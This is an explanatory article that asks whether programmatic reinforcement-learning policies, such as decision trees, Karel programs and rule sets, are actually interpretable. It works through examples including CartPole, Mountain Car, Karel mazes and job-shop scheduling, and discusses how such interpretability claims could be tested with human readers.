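# Do programmatic policies give real interpretability, and how can that be tested?

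## What is a programmatic policy, and why is it expected to be interpretable?

A programmatic policy is a rule for choosing actions, written as a computer program that people can read. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game player or a robot, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Most such agents today choose actions with a neural network, which contains thousands or millions of numbers that a reader can't interpret individually. A programmatic policy uses a decision tree or a short script instead. Researchers usually call these policies interpretable because a person can read them, but few have tested whether someone who has read one can predict what the agent will do.

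### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, usually written π, is a function that takes a state and returns an action. Learning means searching for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

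E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

CartPole is a standard small example in which an agent has to keep a pole upright on a cart that runs along a track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right. It earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 15 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 200 steps have passed.

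A neural policy for this task multiplies the four numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats the procedure over several layers. Out comes a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind and then had an algorithm search for a program that does the same job. With plain names in place of their notation, one program it found is:

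```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (pole velocity) > 0
then push left
else push right
```

A person can work out any single decision of this policy by hand. If the cart has drifted to the right, the sum is positive and tends to produce a push to the left. If the pole is falling quickly to the right, the difference turns negative and the agent pushes right, which brings the cart back under the pole. Oddly, the policy does not use the pole's angle. The network averaged 197.5 points, above the usual threshold of 195 for calling the task solved. The programs averaged 183.2 or 143.2, depending on the optimisation method.

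### Languages and primitives

The search for a program needs boundaries, and a domain-specific language (DSL) provides them. A DSL is a small programming language for one kind of task, and its grammar fixes which programs exist at all. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, illustrate the idea with a toy grammar of three rules:

```
I → if(B) then C
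C → c1 | c2
B → b1 | b2
```

To derive a program, one starts from the symbol I and replaces symbols until no capitals remain. B can become either of two conditions and C either of two actions, so the language contains exactly four programs. It has no loops and no "else", so it cannot express any policy that requires either.

Karel the Robot has a richer grammar. Richard Pattis introduced Karel, a figure on a grid, to teach programming, and researchers now use it as a test bed. The language has five perceptions (front is clear, left is clear, right is clear, marker present, no marker present) and five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick one up). Programs combine these using "if", "if-else", "while" and "repeat", and can be any length.

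These built-in conditions and actions are the language's primitives, which a program uses by name without showing how they work. Karel's primitives do very little, so not much is hidden from the reader. In MicroRTS, a small two-player strategy game that Bashir and colleagues also use, a primitive can do much more. The instruction `harvest(9)` sends a worker to gather resources unless nine workers are already doing so. `attack(Closest)` hides the computation that finds the nearest enemy. The interpreter also skips any instruction that does not apply to the current unit, so a command to train soldiers does nothing when the loop reaches a worker. A reader has to learn all this from the documentation.

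The Maze task shows what a complete program looks like. Karel starts on a random empty square of an 8 × 8 maze and has to find a marker on another. The policy that Bashir and colleagues print for this task is the product of a search algorithm, with no human programmer involved. With plain words in place of Karel's keywords, it reads:

```
1  while this square holds no marker:
2      if the square to the right is free:
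3          turn right
4      otherwise:
5          while the way ahead is blocked:
6              turn left
7      take one step forward
```

Line 1 keeps the program running while Karel's square holds no marker. Line 2 checks the square to Karel's right. If it is free, line 3 turns Karel towards it. If a wall blocks it, lines 5 and 6 turn Karel left, a quarter turn at a time, until the way ahead is free. Line 7 then moves Karel one step forward, and the program returns to line 1.

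In a corridor with a wall on the right and free space ahead, the test in line 2 fails, the inner loop does not run, and Karel walks forward. At a dead end, Karel turns left twice and goes back. At an opening on the right, it takes the opening. Together, these cases amount to the old method of getting through a maze with one hand on the wall, but no line of the program mentions following a wall, so the reader has to infer that description. It is also easy to miss that, on open ground, the seven-line program makes Karel repeatedly turn right and step forward, circling the same four squares forever unless one of them holds the marker.

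The game runs a MicroRTS program from the beginning at every time step, while a Karel program starts once and continues from where it left off after each action. To predict what Karel will do next, a reader therefore needs to know which line the program has reached as well as the state of the grid.

### The main forms

Researchers use "program" for several different things. The simplest is the decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each test compares one state variable with a threshold. An oblique decision tree compares a weighted sum of several variables with the threshold instead. The CartPole rule above is an oblique tree with a single test. Oblique trees can express more with fewer branches, but each branch is harder to read. Bashir and colleagues did not test oblique trees, but they expect that people with ordinary programming experience would find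 them uninterpretable because of the chains of linear functions, while experts might be able to interpret small ones with few non-zero weights.

Neither kind of tree can repeat a behaviour on its own. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how this hurts performance on StairClimber, a Karel task in which the agent climbs a staircase to a marker. A loop around four actions solves it. The paper's looping programs earned the full reward of 1.00, while a decision tree that imitated a trained network earned 0.02.

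A policy can express repetition as a state machine, which has a fixed set of modes, each with its own simple behaviour, and conditions that trigger switches between them. The number of possible switches can grow with the square of the number of modes, which makes large machines unwieldy. A DSL with loops, such as Karel's, expresses repetition directly. Ordinary Python is the least restrictive option. A policy written in Python can define its own variables and functions and use libraries, and no task-specific grammar limits what it may contain.

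These forms overlap. For example, Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes work by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, who fit an oblique tree to a trained agent and then convert the tree into Python, which changes the notation but not the decisions.

### Where the programs come from

Distillation fits a simpler policy to copy the actions of a trained neural network. The best-known example among programmatic policies is Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). Verma and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated car in TORCS, an open-source racing game, then searched for the program whose outputs were closest to the network's on a set of recorded driving situations. After each round, they ran the current program for a lap, computed the network's actions in the situations the program reached, and added those cases to the set. They needed these cases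 because a copy's small errors soon lead it into situations the original never encountered.

NDPS also relies on a sketch, a restricted grammar that a person supplies in advance. For TORCS, the sketch prescribed branches that each hold a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish the race in twelve hours of searching. With it, the search produced an acceleration policy that uses two of the 29 available sensors. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 units of the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise, and every other number is the same in both branches. The network it imitates has three layers of 600 nodes each and some smaller layers, and fully connecting two 600-node layers takes 360,000 weights. The network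 produces faster laps than the program, averaging 54.3 seconds against 61.6 on the easier of two tracks and about 1:50 against 2:39 on the harder one.

A second approach uses the reward to guide the search for a program, without a neural network to copy. LEAPS, Trivedi and colleagues' method, first learns from 50,000 randomly generated Karel programs how to place programs in a continuous space where nearby programs behave similarly. For a new task, it samples points in this space, turns them into programs, runs them, and shifts the sampling towards those that received the most reward. Here too, people supply the language and the random programs. On Harvester, a task whose solution is longer and more complex than most of those programs, LEAPS received a reward of 0.45, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary neural agent.

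In a third, more recent approach, a language model writes the policy, often in Python, from a description of the task. An automatic procedure then runs the code and keeps the versions that score well.

### Four claimed benefits

Advocates of programmatic policies promise that people can read them, software can verify them, users can edit them, and they generalize to situations the agent did not meet in training. These claims often appear together, but they are supported by different kinds of evidence.

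There is good experimental evidence that programmatic policies carry over to new environments. Verma and colleagues trained policies on one track and ran them on others of similar difficulty. The programs finished on all four new tracks, while the neural network crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. Trivedi and colleagues moved their Maze programs from an 8 × 8 grid to a 100 × 100 grid, and the reward stayed at 1.00. A neural agent that had also scored 1.00 on the small maze fell to 0.04 on the large one. Both received only Karel's immediate surroundings as input, which doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so the form of the policy does seem to help.

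A policy's programmatic form helps even if nobody reads the program. Verma and colleagues attribute the smoother driving of their programs to the constraints of the sketch, which limit the policies the search can reach and rule out the jerky steering the network had learned. Verification does not require reading the program either. Verma and colleagues used a solver to prove that the acceleration command cannot jump by 0.49 or more while the engine speed is nearly steady, and a person needs to understand only that property.

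By contrast, the claim that people can read a programmatic policy is only about human understanding. The claim that they can edit it is partly about understanding. A user who repairs a policy on purpose must understand at least the part that needs repair, but a user can also improve a score by trying changes and watching the result. A programmatic policy could transfer well and pass formal verification even if its readers had no idea how it behaves, so success at either is not evidence that people understand it.

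### Interpretability by printed example

According to Bashir and colleagues, papers on programmatic policies commonly present specific programs and assert that they are interpretable. Their examples include the NDPS and LEAPS papers and one that Lelis himself co-wrote.

The NDPS paper treats its policies as interpretable almost by definition. Verma and colleagues explain that the programming language and the sketch characterise what they consider interpretable. Any program the search returns therefore counts as interpretable, whether or not a reader can understand it. In their evaluation, they write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", call the programs "compact and human-readable by construction", and give the acceleration policy as an example. The example is fair, since a reader who knows PID control can follow it without much trouble. But its readability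 depends heavily on that knowledge and on the search procedure, which preferred the program with fewer branches when two had nearly equal lap times. The example does not show that another program from the same sketch, with the five nested conditions the search allowed, would be as clear.

Eight years later the practice continues. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply programmatic policies to job shop scheduling, where a factory must assign the operations of many jobs to machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Their method, ProRL, searches for programs that choose, at each decision, one of five familiar rules of thumb, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". The choice depends on five summary quantities, each between 0 and 1: the imbalance of load between machines (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of operations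 available (AO), the imbalance of remaining time between jobs (JD) and the spread of the remaining operation times (ST). The policy they print begins with this condition:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the first condition holds, the policy picks the job with the most work remaining. If not, it uses a second condition of the same form, also with six weighted terms including the constant, to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the job whose next operation is shortest. The program is therefore an oblique decision tree with two tests.

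A single decision is easy to work out by hand. If all five quantities are 0.5, the first condition's sum is 0.235, so the policy favours the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7 and the others stay at 0.5, that sum drops to −0.133, the second condition comes to 0.307, and the policy favours the job with the fewest operations left. It is much harder to see what the rule does over a whole schedule, because every assignment changes the five quantities, and the largest test problems, with 100 jobs on 20 machines, contain 2,000 operations. Hu and colleagues summarise the first condition as a preference for the most remaining work when many operations are available and their times vary little. This summary omits three of the five quantities, which have weights of about 0.8 each and can together change the decision.

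Hu and colleagues claim that people can understand, verify and edit such programs. As evidence, they give the printed policy, an explanation of it by ChatGPT-4.1, and a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions in which the three outcomes form separate clusters. They present the plot as policy verification, but it doesn't prove any property of the policy, and nobody other than the researchers had to read the program. They concede that large programs are hard to understand and cap the depth at four, though a full tree of that depth would still have fifteen conditions and ninety weights. They leave studies with human subjects to future work. The scheduling results are still strong. On those largest problems, the schedules ran about 1% longer than the best known, compared with nearly 8% for the best simple rule.

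The survey by Saulières, which covers papers up to 2024, counts 88 works that make an agent understandable through an interpretable policy. Of these, 54 learn such a policy directly and 34 fit one to an opaque agent (the entries listed for the second group add up to 35). Decision trees account for 27 of the 88 works, and programs in the narrow sense for only eight. The total slightly overstates the amount of work on interpretability, since according to the survey at least a dozen of these works did not have it as their aim. The survey also defines a program as a "symbolic, executable, and understandable policy representation", which again assumes that programs are understandable instead of testing whether they are.

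Saulières mentions a user study by Silva and colleagues in which decision trees were found to be more interpretable than a neural network. But beating a neural network is a low bar, and decision trees are the simplest form of programmatic policy. Bashir and colleagues point out that a neural network is itself a program, in a language whose constructs add layers and nodes, yet nobody considers it readable for that reason. Two programs in the same domain-specific language can also differ widely in how clear they are. So neither the fact that a policy is a program nor one well-chosen example is enough to show that programmatic policies are interpretable.

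## What would have to be true for a policy to count as interpretable?

Researchers developed most definitions of interpretability for classifiers, which take one input and return one label. These definitions capture only part of what a reader may want to know about a policy, because each action changes the state in which the agent chooses the next one.

### Following one decision and taking in the whole policy

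Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it stands for several different ideas. Some of these concern transparency, or how well a person can understand how a model works, and Lipton distinguished three forms of it. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure, and holds if, for example, someone can prove that training will reach a unique solution.

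Lipton also noted that simulatability has two senses, because a single answer may use only a small part of a model. A policy is simulatable in the step sense if a person can work out its action in a given state by hand, and in the whole sense if a person can take in the entire policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, apply this distinction to reinforcement learning and build automatic measures on it. They also use it to criticise papers that judge a decision tree by its number of nodes alone, since a reader follows only one path through the tree to find an action.

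A policy can be much easier to simulate in one sense than in the other. A tree with 20 levels can contain 1,048,575 tests, but a reader needs at most 20 of them to find an action. A neural network for CartPole with eight units in its middle layer contains 58 numbers, and a reader needs all of them for every decision. The tree is easier in the step sense, but the network gives the reader far less to take in. Lipton argues on these grounds that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network, and that no class of models is interpretable by nature. Small size does not guarantee simulatability in the whole sense, though, because a person can read 58 numbers in a minute and still have no idea what the network does with them.

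Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he expects the limits of human cognition to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

Decomposability requires inputs that mean something to the reader, and even then the weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weakened immunity. The same caution applies to the scheduling rule of Hu and colleagues, because each weight describes the effect of one quantity only when the other four are also in the rule.

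Algorithmic transparency matters least to someone reading a finished policy. The Karel programs that Bashir and colleagues studied came from stochastic hill climbing, a search that tries random changes to a program and keeps those that help. The result of such a search is hard to predict, but this does not make the seven-line Maze program any harder to follow.

### Five questions about one small rule

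A reader may want to know what the agent will do next, how changing an input would affect its action, how a whole episode will unfold, whether some event can ever happen, or why the rule works. Even a very small policy can make some of these questions easy to answer and leave others unanswered.

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, give a good example for the Mountain Car task. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first back up the slope on the left. The policy receives the car's position and velocity and chooses an acceleration. Orfanos and Lelis trained a network with a single hidden unit, translated it into a program, and simplified the program to this rule:

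```
if velocity <= 0:
    accelerate left
else:
    accelerate right
```

The rule earned an average reward of 92.2, and 90 counts as solving the task.

Anyone can work out the next action. If the car is rolling left, it accelerates left. Anyone can see just as easily how changing an input would affect that action. Reversing the velocity reverses the push, while changing the position has no effect.

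With longer formulas, a person may be able to answer one of these two questions but not the other, and researchers test them separately. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output, from counterfactual simulation, in which a person says what would have to change to produce a different output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey with one set of questions about a formula's output and another about its behaviour as one variable moves through an interval.

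A reader cannot tell from the program alone how many times the car will swing back and forth in an episode before it reaches the top, or whether it will get there at all. That also depends on the shape of the valley, gravity and the engine's power, none of which appear in the code. Even a reader who knew all three would have to apply the rule and then the laws of motion at every step of the episode.

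Some questions about what never happens can be answered from the program alone, while others also depend on the environment. The program alone shows that the car never accelerates right while it is rolling left. The limit that Verma and colleagues proved on jumps in their acceleration command is also a property of a program's outputs. But whether the car ever gets stuck depends on both the program and the valley. If the engine were strong enough to climb the left slope, a car starting at rest would accelerate left, keep moving left, and never turn back.

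The rule works because pushing in the direction of motion adds energy on every swing until the car has enough to clear the hill. A reader who knows some mechanics may see this quickly, but nothing in the code indicates it. Someone who understands why the rule works is better able to foresee the failure with a stronger engine than someone who has only memorised the two branches.

The rule is also a simplified version of the program that training produced. Orfanos and Lelis dropped the original's other terms because the velocity term dominates them. Near zero speed, however, the velocity term almost vanishes and the other terms can decide the action. The original averaged 92.8, similar to the simplified rule, but similar scores don't show that the two programs choose the same action in every state. Someone who learned the simplified rule could therefore make mistakes about the original.

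### Why program form does not settle the matter

Being a program may not be enough to make a policy interpretable for any of these questions. The main reason for doubt is a mathematical link between neural networks and oblique decision trees, which test weighted sums of several variables.

A ReLU network, a very common kind of neural network, can be rewritten as nested "if" statements. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once a person knows which units are active (have positive sums) for an input, the rest of the arithmetic reduces to one linear formula. The program therefore tests whether the first unit's sum is positive, then the second's, and so on, and each path ends in the linear formula for that combination of active units. Orfanos and Lelis prove that the resulting oblique tree gives the same output as the network for every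 input.

Their worked example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and three hidden units. For *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = −0.5, the sums of the first two units are negative, so both output zero. The third unit gives

*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 1.2 = 1.75,

and the network's output is 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5. In the tree, the same input fails the first two tests, passes the third and arrives at the formula

1.2*x*₁ − 0.12*x*₂ + 2.84,

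which also equals 3.5. Three hidden units produce eight paths of this kind. A complete tree for 32 units would have more than four billion.

Bashir and colleagues say that oblique trees are equivalent to ReLU networks, citing Orfanos and Lelis and also Lee and Jaakkola's *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019), but the results in those papers are slightly narrower. Every ordinary ReLU network of the kind Orfanos and Lelis consider has an equivalent oblique tree, provided that the tree may have linear formulas at its leaves when the output is a number. The reverse does not hold exactly, because a ReLU network's numerical output is continuous and a tree's can jump. To allow for jumps, Lee and Jaakkola define a related type, the locally constant network, whose output stays fixed as long as the same units are active. They prove that these networks express exactly the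 same functions as oblique trees with fixed values at their leaves, though a network with 12 units can represent a tree with 4,095 tests.

Either result is enough to support the objection. If every program made of "if" statements and weighted sums were interpretable, then ReLU networks would be too, because an automatic procedure can turn them into such programs without changing their outputs. Hardly anyone who works on programmatic policies would accept that conclusion.

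Orfanos and Lelis derived such programs from trained networks with 32 hidden units, removing every branch that the agent did not reach. For a simulated two-legged walker, 100 episodes still involved roughly 5,000 different combinations of active units, each with its own linear formulas for the joints. Nobody is likely to understand the resulting program, and Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that their longer policies may be less interpretable.

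The objection is compatible with some notations being clearer than others. Roman and Arabic numerals express the same quantities, but long multiplication is far easier with Arabic numerals. A defender of programmatic policies can therefore reply that the programs worth having are small, use few variables in each test, and refer to things people recognise, such as position and speed. The two-branch Mountain Car rule fits this description and is easier to use than a page of weights.

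Researchers can also aim for such programs during training. Orfanos and Lelis use L1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero, so that variables drop out of the tests. It works best for networks with one hidden layer, because the tests in the tree then use the first-layer weights directly. With more layers, later tests combine many weights, so fewer of their coefficients are zero. Even in a favourable case, the program may remain hard to read. For Pendulum, a task where the agent must balance a swinging rod upright, Orfanos and Lelis applied a strong penalty and obtained a policy that has only one test but still contains 28 numerical constants.

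Familiar variables do not remove the arithmetic either. Kohler and colleagues print a policy for a version of Mountain Car with three actions. It computes a score for each action from the position *x* and the velocity *v*, and takes the action with the highest score:

```
push left:    0.969·x - 30.830·v + 0.575
do not push: -0.205·x + 22.592·v - 0.63
push right:  -0.763·x +  8.237·v + 0.054
```

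By subtracting one score from another, a reader can find that near the bottom of the valley, at *x* = −0.5, the agent pushes left if the velocity is below about −0.009, pushes right if it is between about −0.009 and 0.067, and coasts if it is higher. This is close to the two-branch rule, with some coasting at high speed. Finding this takes some algebra, even though the policy has only nine constants and two well-understood variables.

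The reply about small programs is plausible, but it is a prediction about readers that researchers often assume to be true. Mansour and colleagues, for example, show that a small oblique tree can always solve certain mazes optimally, and they infer that good performance there does not require giving up interpretability. Kohler and colleagues criticise this inference, asking how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge the same gap in their own work. They write that interpretable models were their main objective, but that they assumed oblique trees to be inherently interpretable. They say future research needs to check this assumption.

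### What would count as evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation for interpretability. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do all or part of a real task with the help of the model or explanation. For a driving policy, engineers might look for faults in the program that controls an actual vehicle. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do when another person explains the system to them.

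Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. Participants may be members of the public, who might predict an output or choose the better of two explanations. These experiments are cheaper and easier to control, but their value depends on whether the simplified task preserves what matters in the real one. For instance, testing whether a person can predict Karel's next turn may reveal little about whether they could repair the program.

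Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compare policies by a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Much of the work on programmatic policies uses such stand-ins without that validation, including the depth limit that Hu and colleagues placed on their scheduling programs.

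An older standard is stricter. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie divided learning systems into three grades, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates. A weak learner improves its predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates its result in a form that measurably improves a person's performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) specifies that the improvement must appear on cases the person has not seen.

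A learner that returns a programmatic policy can reach Michie's strong grade just by improving with experience and printing its program. People who argue that such policies are interpretable usually show only this much. The learner reaches the ultra-strong grade only if people who study the program do better than people who only watch recordings of the agent. The second group is a necessary control because people can learn a lot about a simple agent by watching it, and a test without that group would credit the program with that knowledge.

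Symbolic theories can also fail the criterion. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports experiments with simple two-person games in which the machine-learned theories were all symbolic, but some helped people and others left them worse off than learning unaided.

Michie's criterion defines understanding imperfectly. A person may play better by following a rule by rote, without knowing why it works. It is also possible for an expert to understand a program completely and play no better, because it contains only what the expert already knew. Researchers therefore have to measure a task that matches the kind of understanding they claim.

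### A claim about a policy, a reader, a time limit and a question

These considerations suggest that "this policy is interpretable" is an incomplete statement, like "this book is easy", because it leaves out the reader and the task. Bashir and colleagues write that any assessment has to assume a certain level of knowledge and a limited amount of thinking time. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that needs vary with the task. A doctor at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend days on a model. One user may want the reason for a single decision, while another wants the general pattern.

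A complete claim that a policy is interpretable names the policy, the reader, the time available and the question. One such claim is that second-year computing students who have ten minutes with the seven-line Maze program can say where Karel will be after 15 steps, in at least nine out of ten mazes they have not seen. This could be true even if a similar claim about first-year students, or about why the program finds the marker, is false. Claims in this form are less convenient than calling a whole class of policies interpretable, but researchers can test them.

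In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) take a more formal approach. They agree that interpretability is relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system. From premises about that entity, they derive mathematical conditions that a model must meet. Different premises would give a different theory, just as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry.

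Barbiero and colleagues' main example is a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to assign values to them and limited computing capacity. For this user, a model has to meet three conditions. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, so that whatever makes an object larger for the user also raises the model's value for "size". The output must depend only on those shared concepts. The model must also combine them in ways the user can process, so a rule with a thousand conditions would fail. Barbiero and colleagues turn these requirements into constraints that a computer can measure or that can be built into a model's architecture. They report language models that meet the constraints and perform as well as comparable opaque ones, and they conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how models are designed.

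The approach is better than printing an example and calling it readable, because it forces researchers to state their assumptions about the user. Once those assumptions are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question. But "interpretable" then means interpretable to the assumed user, and only observation can show whether actual people resemble that user. A proof cannot establish how many conditions a programmer can keep in mind, or whether MicroRTS players understand "closest" the way the game defines it. The theory also describes a model as a function from one input to one output, which for a policy covers the next action but not the episode that follows.

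## How can code be readable and its behaviour still be unclear?

A program has surface legibility if a reader can follow every line of it. That reader may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. This is most obvious with very long programs, but a three-line policy can be just as hard to predict, for several reasons.

### Numbers without a meaning of their own

The three-action Mountain Car policy that Kohler and colleagues print consists of one formula per action. Suppose the car stands still at position *x* = −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley. The scores are then:

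```
push left:    0.969·(-0.5) - 30.830·0 + 0.575 =  0.09
do not push: -0.205·(-0.5) + 22.592·0 - 0.63  = -0.53
push right:  -0.763·(-0.5) +  8.237·0 + 0.054 =  0.44
```

Pushing right has the highest score, so the agent pushes right. If the car is instead rolling left with velocity *v* = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the agent pushes left.

Comparing the two pushes across the whole valley shows where the agent switches between them. Pushing right scores higher than pushing left when

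−0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054 > 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575.

Collecting the terms gives 39.067*v* > 1.732*x* + 0.521, or

*v* > 0.0443*x* + 0.0133.

Near the bottom of the valley, this is close to the two-branch rule of pushing the way the car is moving. But the boundary is tilted, so that rule fails for slow cars on the slopes. For example, at *x* = −1, a car rolling left at any speed below 0.031 is pushed right.

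A reader who looked only at the constants could easily overestimate how much velocity matters relative to position. In the formula for pushing left, the weight on velocity is 32 times the weight on position. But in the standard version of the task, position varies over 1.8 units and velocity over only 0.14, so velocity can shift the score only about two and a half times as much as position can. The agent's choice also depends only on how the scores compare, so adding 10*x* + 5 to all three formulas would change every line of the policy without changing the agent's actions.

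Numbers can matter just as much in policies that seem to consist of words. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, a method that learns weighted rules in formal logic. In GetOut, a game in which the agent must fetch a key and reach a door, one rule amounts to "jump if an enemy is close by" and has a weight of 0.574, while another amounts to "go right if you have the key and the door is to the right" and has a weight of 0.562. The agent gives each condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, combines these degrees with the weights, and turns the results into a probability for each action, rather than simply obeying the first rule that applies.

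Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the weights contribute by setting them all to 1 and keeping the rules. In Loot, a game with keys and chests, the average return fell from 5.66 to 0.51, while a random agent earned 0.57. Part of the drop may come from useless rules that training had given low weights. Even so, a reader who saw the rules without their weights would not know which ones to disregard.

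### Strategies that appear only in action

The strategy of backing up one slope to gain speed for the other is not spelled out in the three formulas or the two-branch rule, and a reader needs the laws of motion to discover it. In the standard version of the task, a push changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, and the slope changes it by −0.0025·cos(3*x*).

With these two facts, a reader can work out what happens to a car that starts at rest at −0.5. The agent pushes right, but at about −0.39 the slope becomes too steep for the engine. Momentum carries the car to about −0.27, where it stops and rolls back. The agent now pushes left. At about −0.92 it starts pushing right again, although the car is still climbing the left slope, and the car comes to a halt near −1.0. From there the car picks up enough speed on the way down to reach the goal at 0.5. The trip takes more than a hundred decisions,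 and a reader using the rule "push the way the car is moving" would predict several of them wrongly on the left slope.

Kohler and colleagues suggest that a key difference between interpreting a policy and interpreting a classifier could be that an operator may have to reread the policy at every step until the episode ends.

### Loops and memory

To predict a Karel program, a reader has to keep track of how far it has got, and loops can make this difficult. The following program uses only Karel's ordinary instructions:

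```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 6 times:
        take one step forward
    turn left
```

On open ground, Karel walks around the edge of a square. Its surroundings look the same everywhere, yet it turns in some cells and steps forward in others, because the interpreter keeps a count that does not appear on the grid. To predict Karel's next action after the first 17, a reader has to reconstruct that count. Each side takes seven actions, including the turn, so Karel has finished two sides and taken three steps along the third, and its next action is another step.

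This is manageable because the program fixes the number of repetitions. When the number depends on a condition, even a tiny loop can be unpredictable. A famous example from mathematics, the Collatz problem, starts with any positive whole number *n*:

```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:
        replace n with n / 2
    otherwise:
        replace n with 3n + 1
```

Each line of a program can be easy to follow while its overall behaviour remains unclear. Consider a loop that halves *n* if it is even, replaces it with 3*n* + 1 if it is odd, and stops when *n* reaches 1. The loop runs 10 times starting from 26 and 18 times from 28, but 111 times from 27, with *n* climbing as high as 9,232. Nobody has proved that it ends for every starting number.

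Few policies contain anything this perverse, but loops complicate measuring how readable a policy is. Kohler and colleagues first rewrite each policy as a plain sequence of tests and sums. They point out that if the number of times a loop runs depends on the state, the rewritten version will change size from one step to the next.

### Primitives that hide the hard part

Kohler and colleagues also give an extreme example of hidden complexity, a program that loads a saved policy from a file and then runs the line `action = policy.predict(s)` at every step. Anyone who knows a little Python can read this code, but it would look the same whether the file held the nine Mountain Car constants or a network with a million weights.

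Primitives in published policies are usually more informative than `predict`, but they can still hide a lot. In NUDGE's rule about jumping, the condition "close by" stands for a function that converts the distance between two objects into a degree of truth. The rule does not include the distance at which this degree becomes high, which a player needs to know to predict when the agent will jump.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, hide much more, and do so deliberately. They argue that rules for individual joystick movements become too numerous to read. Their system, NEXUS, therefore uses rules only to choose between skills, and leaves the movements to a separate neural network for each skill. One of their test games is Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface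 for oxygen. The rules are:

```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board:
    use the skill "surface"
otherwise, if an enemy is close by:
    use the skill "fight enemies"
otherwise, if a diver is available:
    use the skill "rescue divers"
otherwise:
    use the skill "fight enemies"
```

To show that this is simpler than earlier work, Emunds and colleagues count rules, conditions (which they call predicates) and the average number of checks per decision. They apply the same counts to a NUDGE policy for Seaquest and to a second version of NEXUS in which the rules only narrow the choice of skill.

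| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions | Average checks | What neural networks decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 | None of the actions |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 | Every movement and shot |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the choice | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Every movement and shot, and often the skill |

The counts for NEXUS leave out its three skill networks. Each has three layers of 64 units, so the connections between those layers alone take 8,192 weights, or 24,576 in total. The comparison is therefore between NUDGE's rules, which pick joystick actions, and NEXUS's rules, which pick one of three goals. For instance, one NUDGE rule makes the submarine fire left if it faces left and a visible enemy is at the same depth on that side, while the readable part of NEXUS doesn't specify when to fire.

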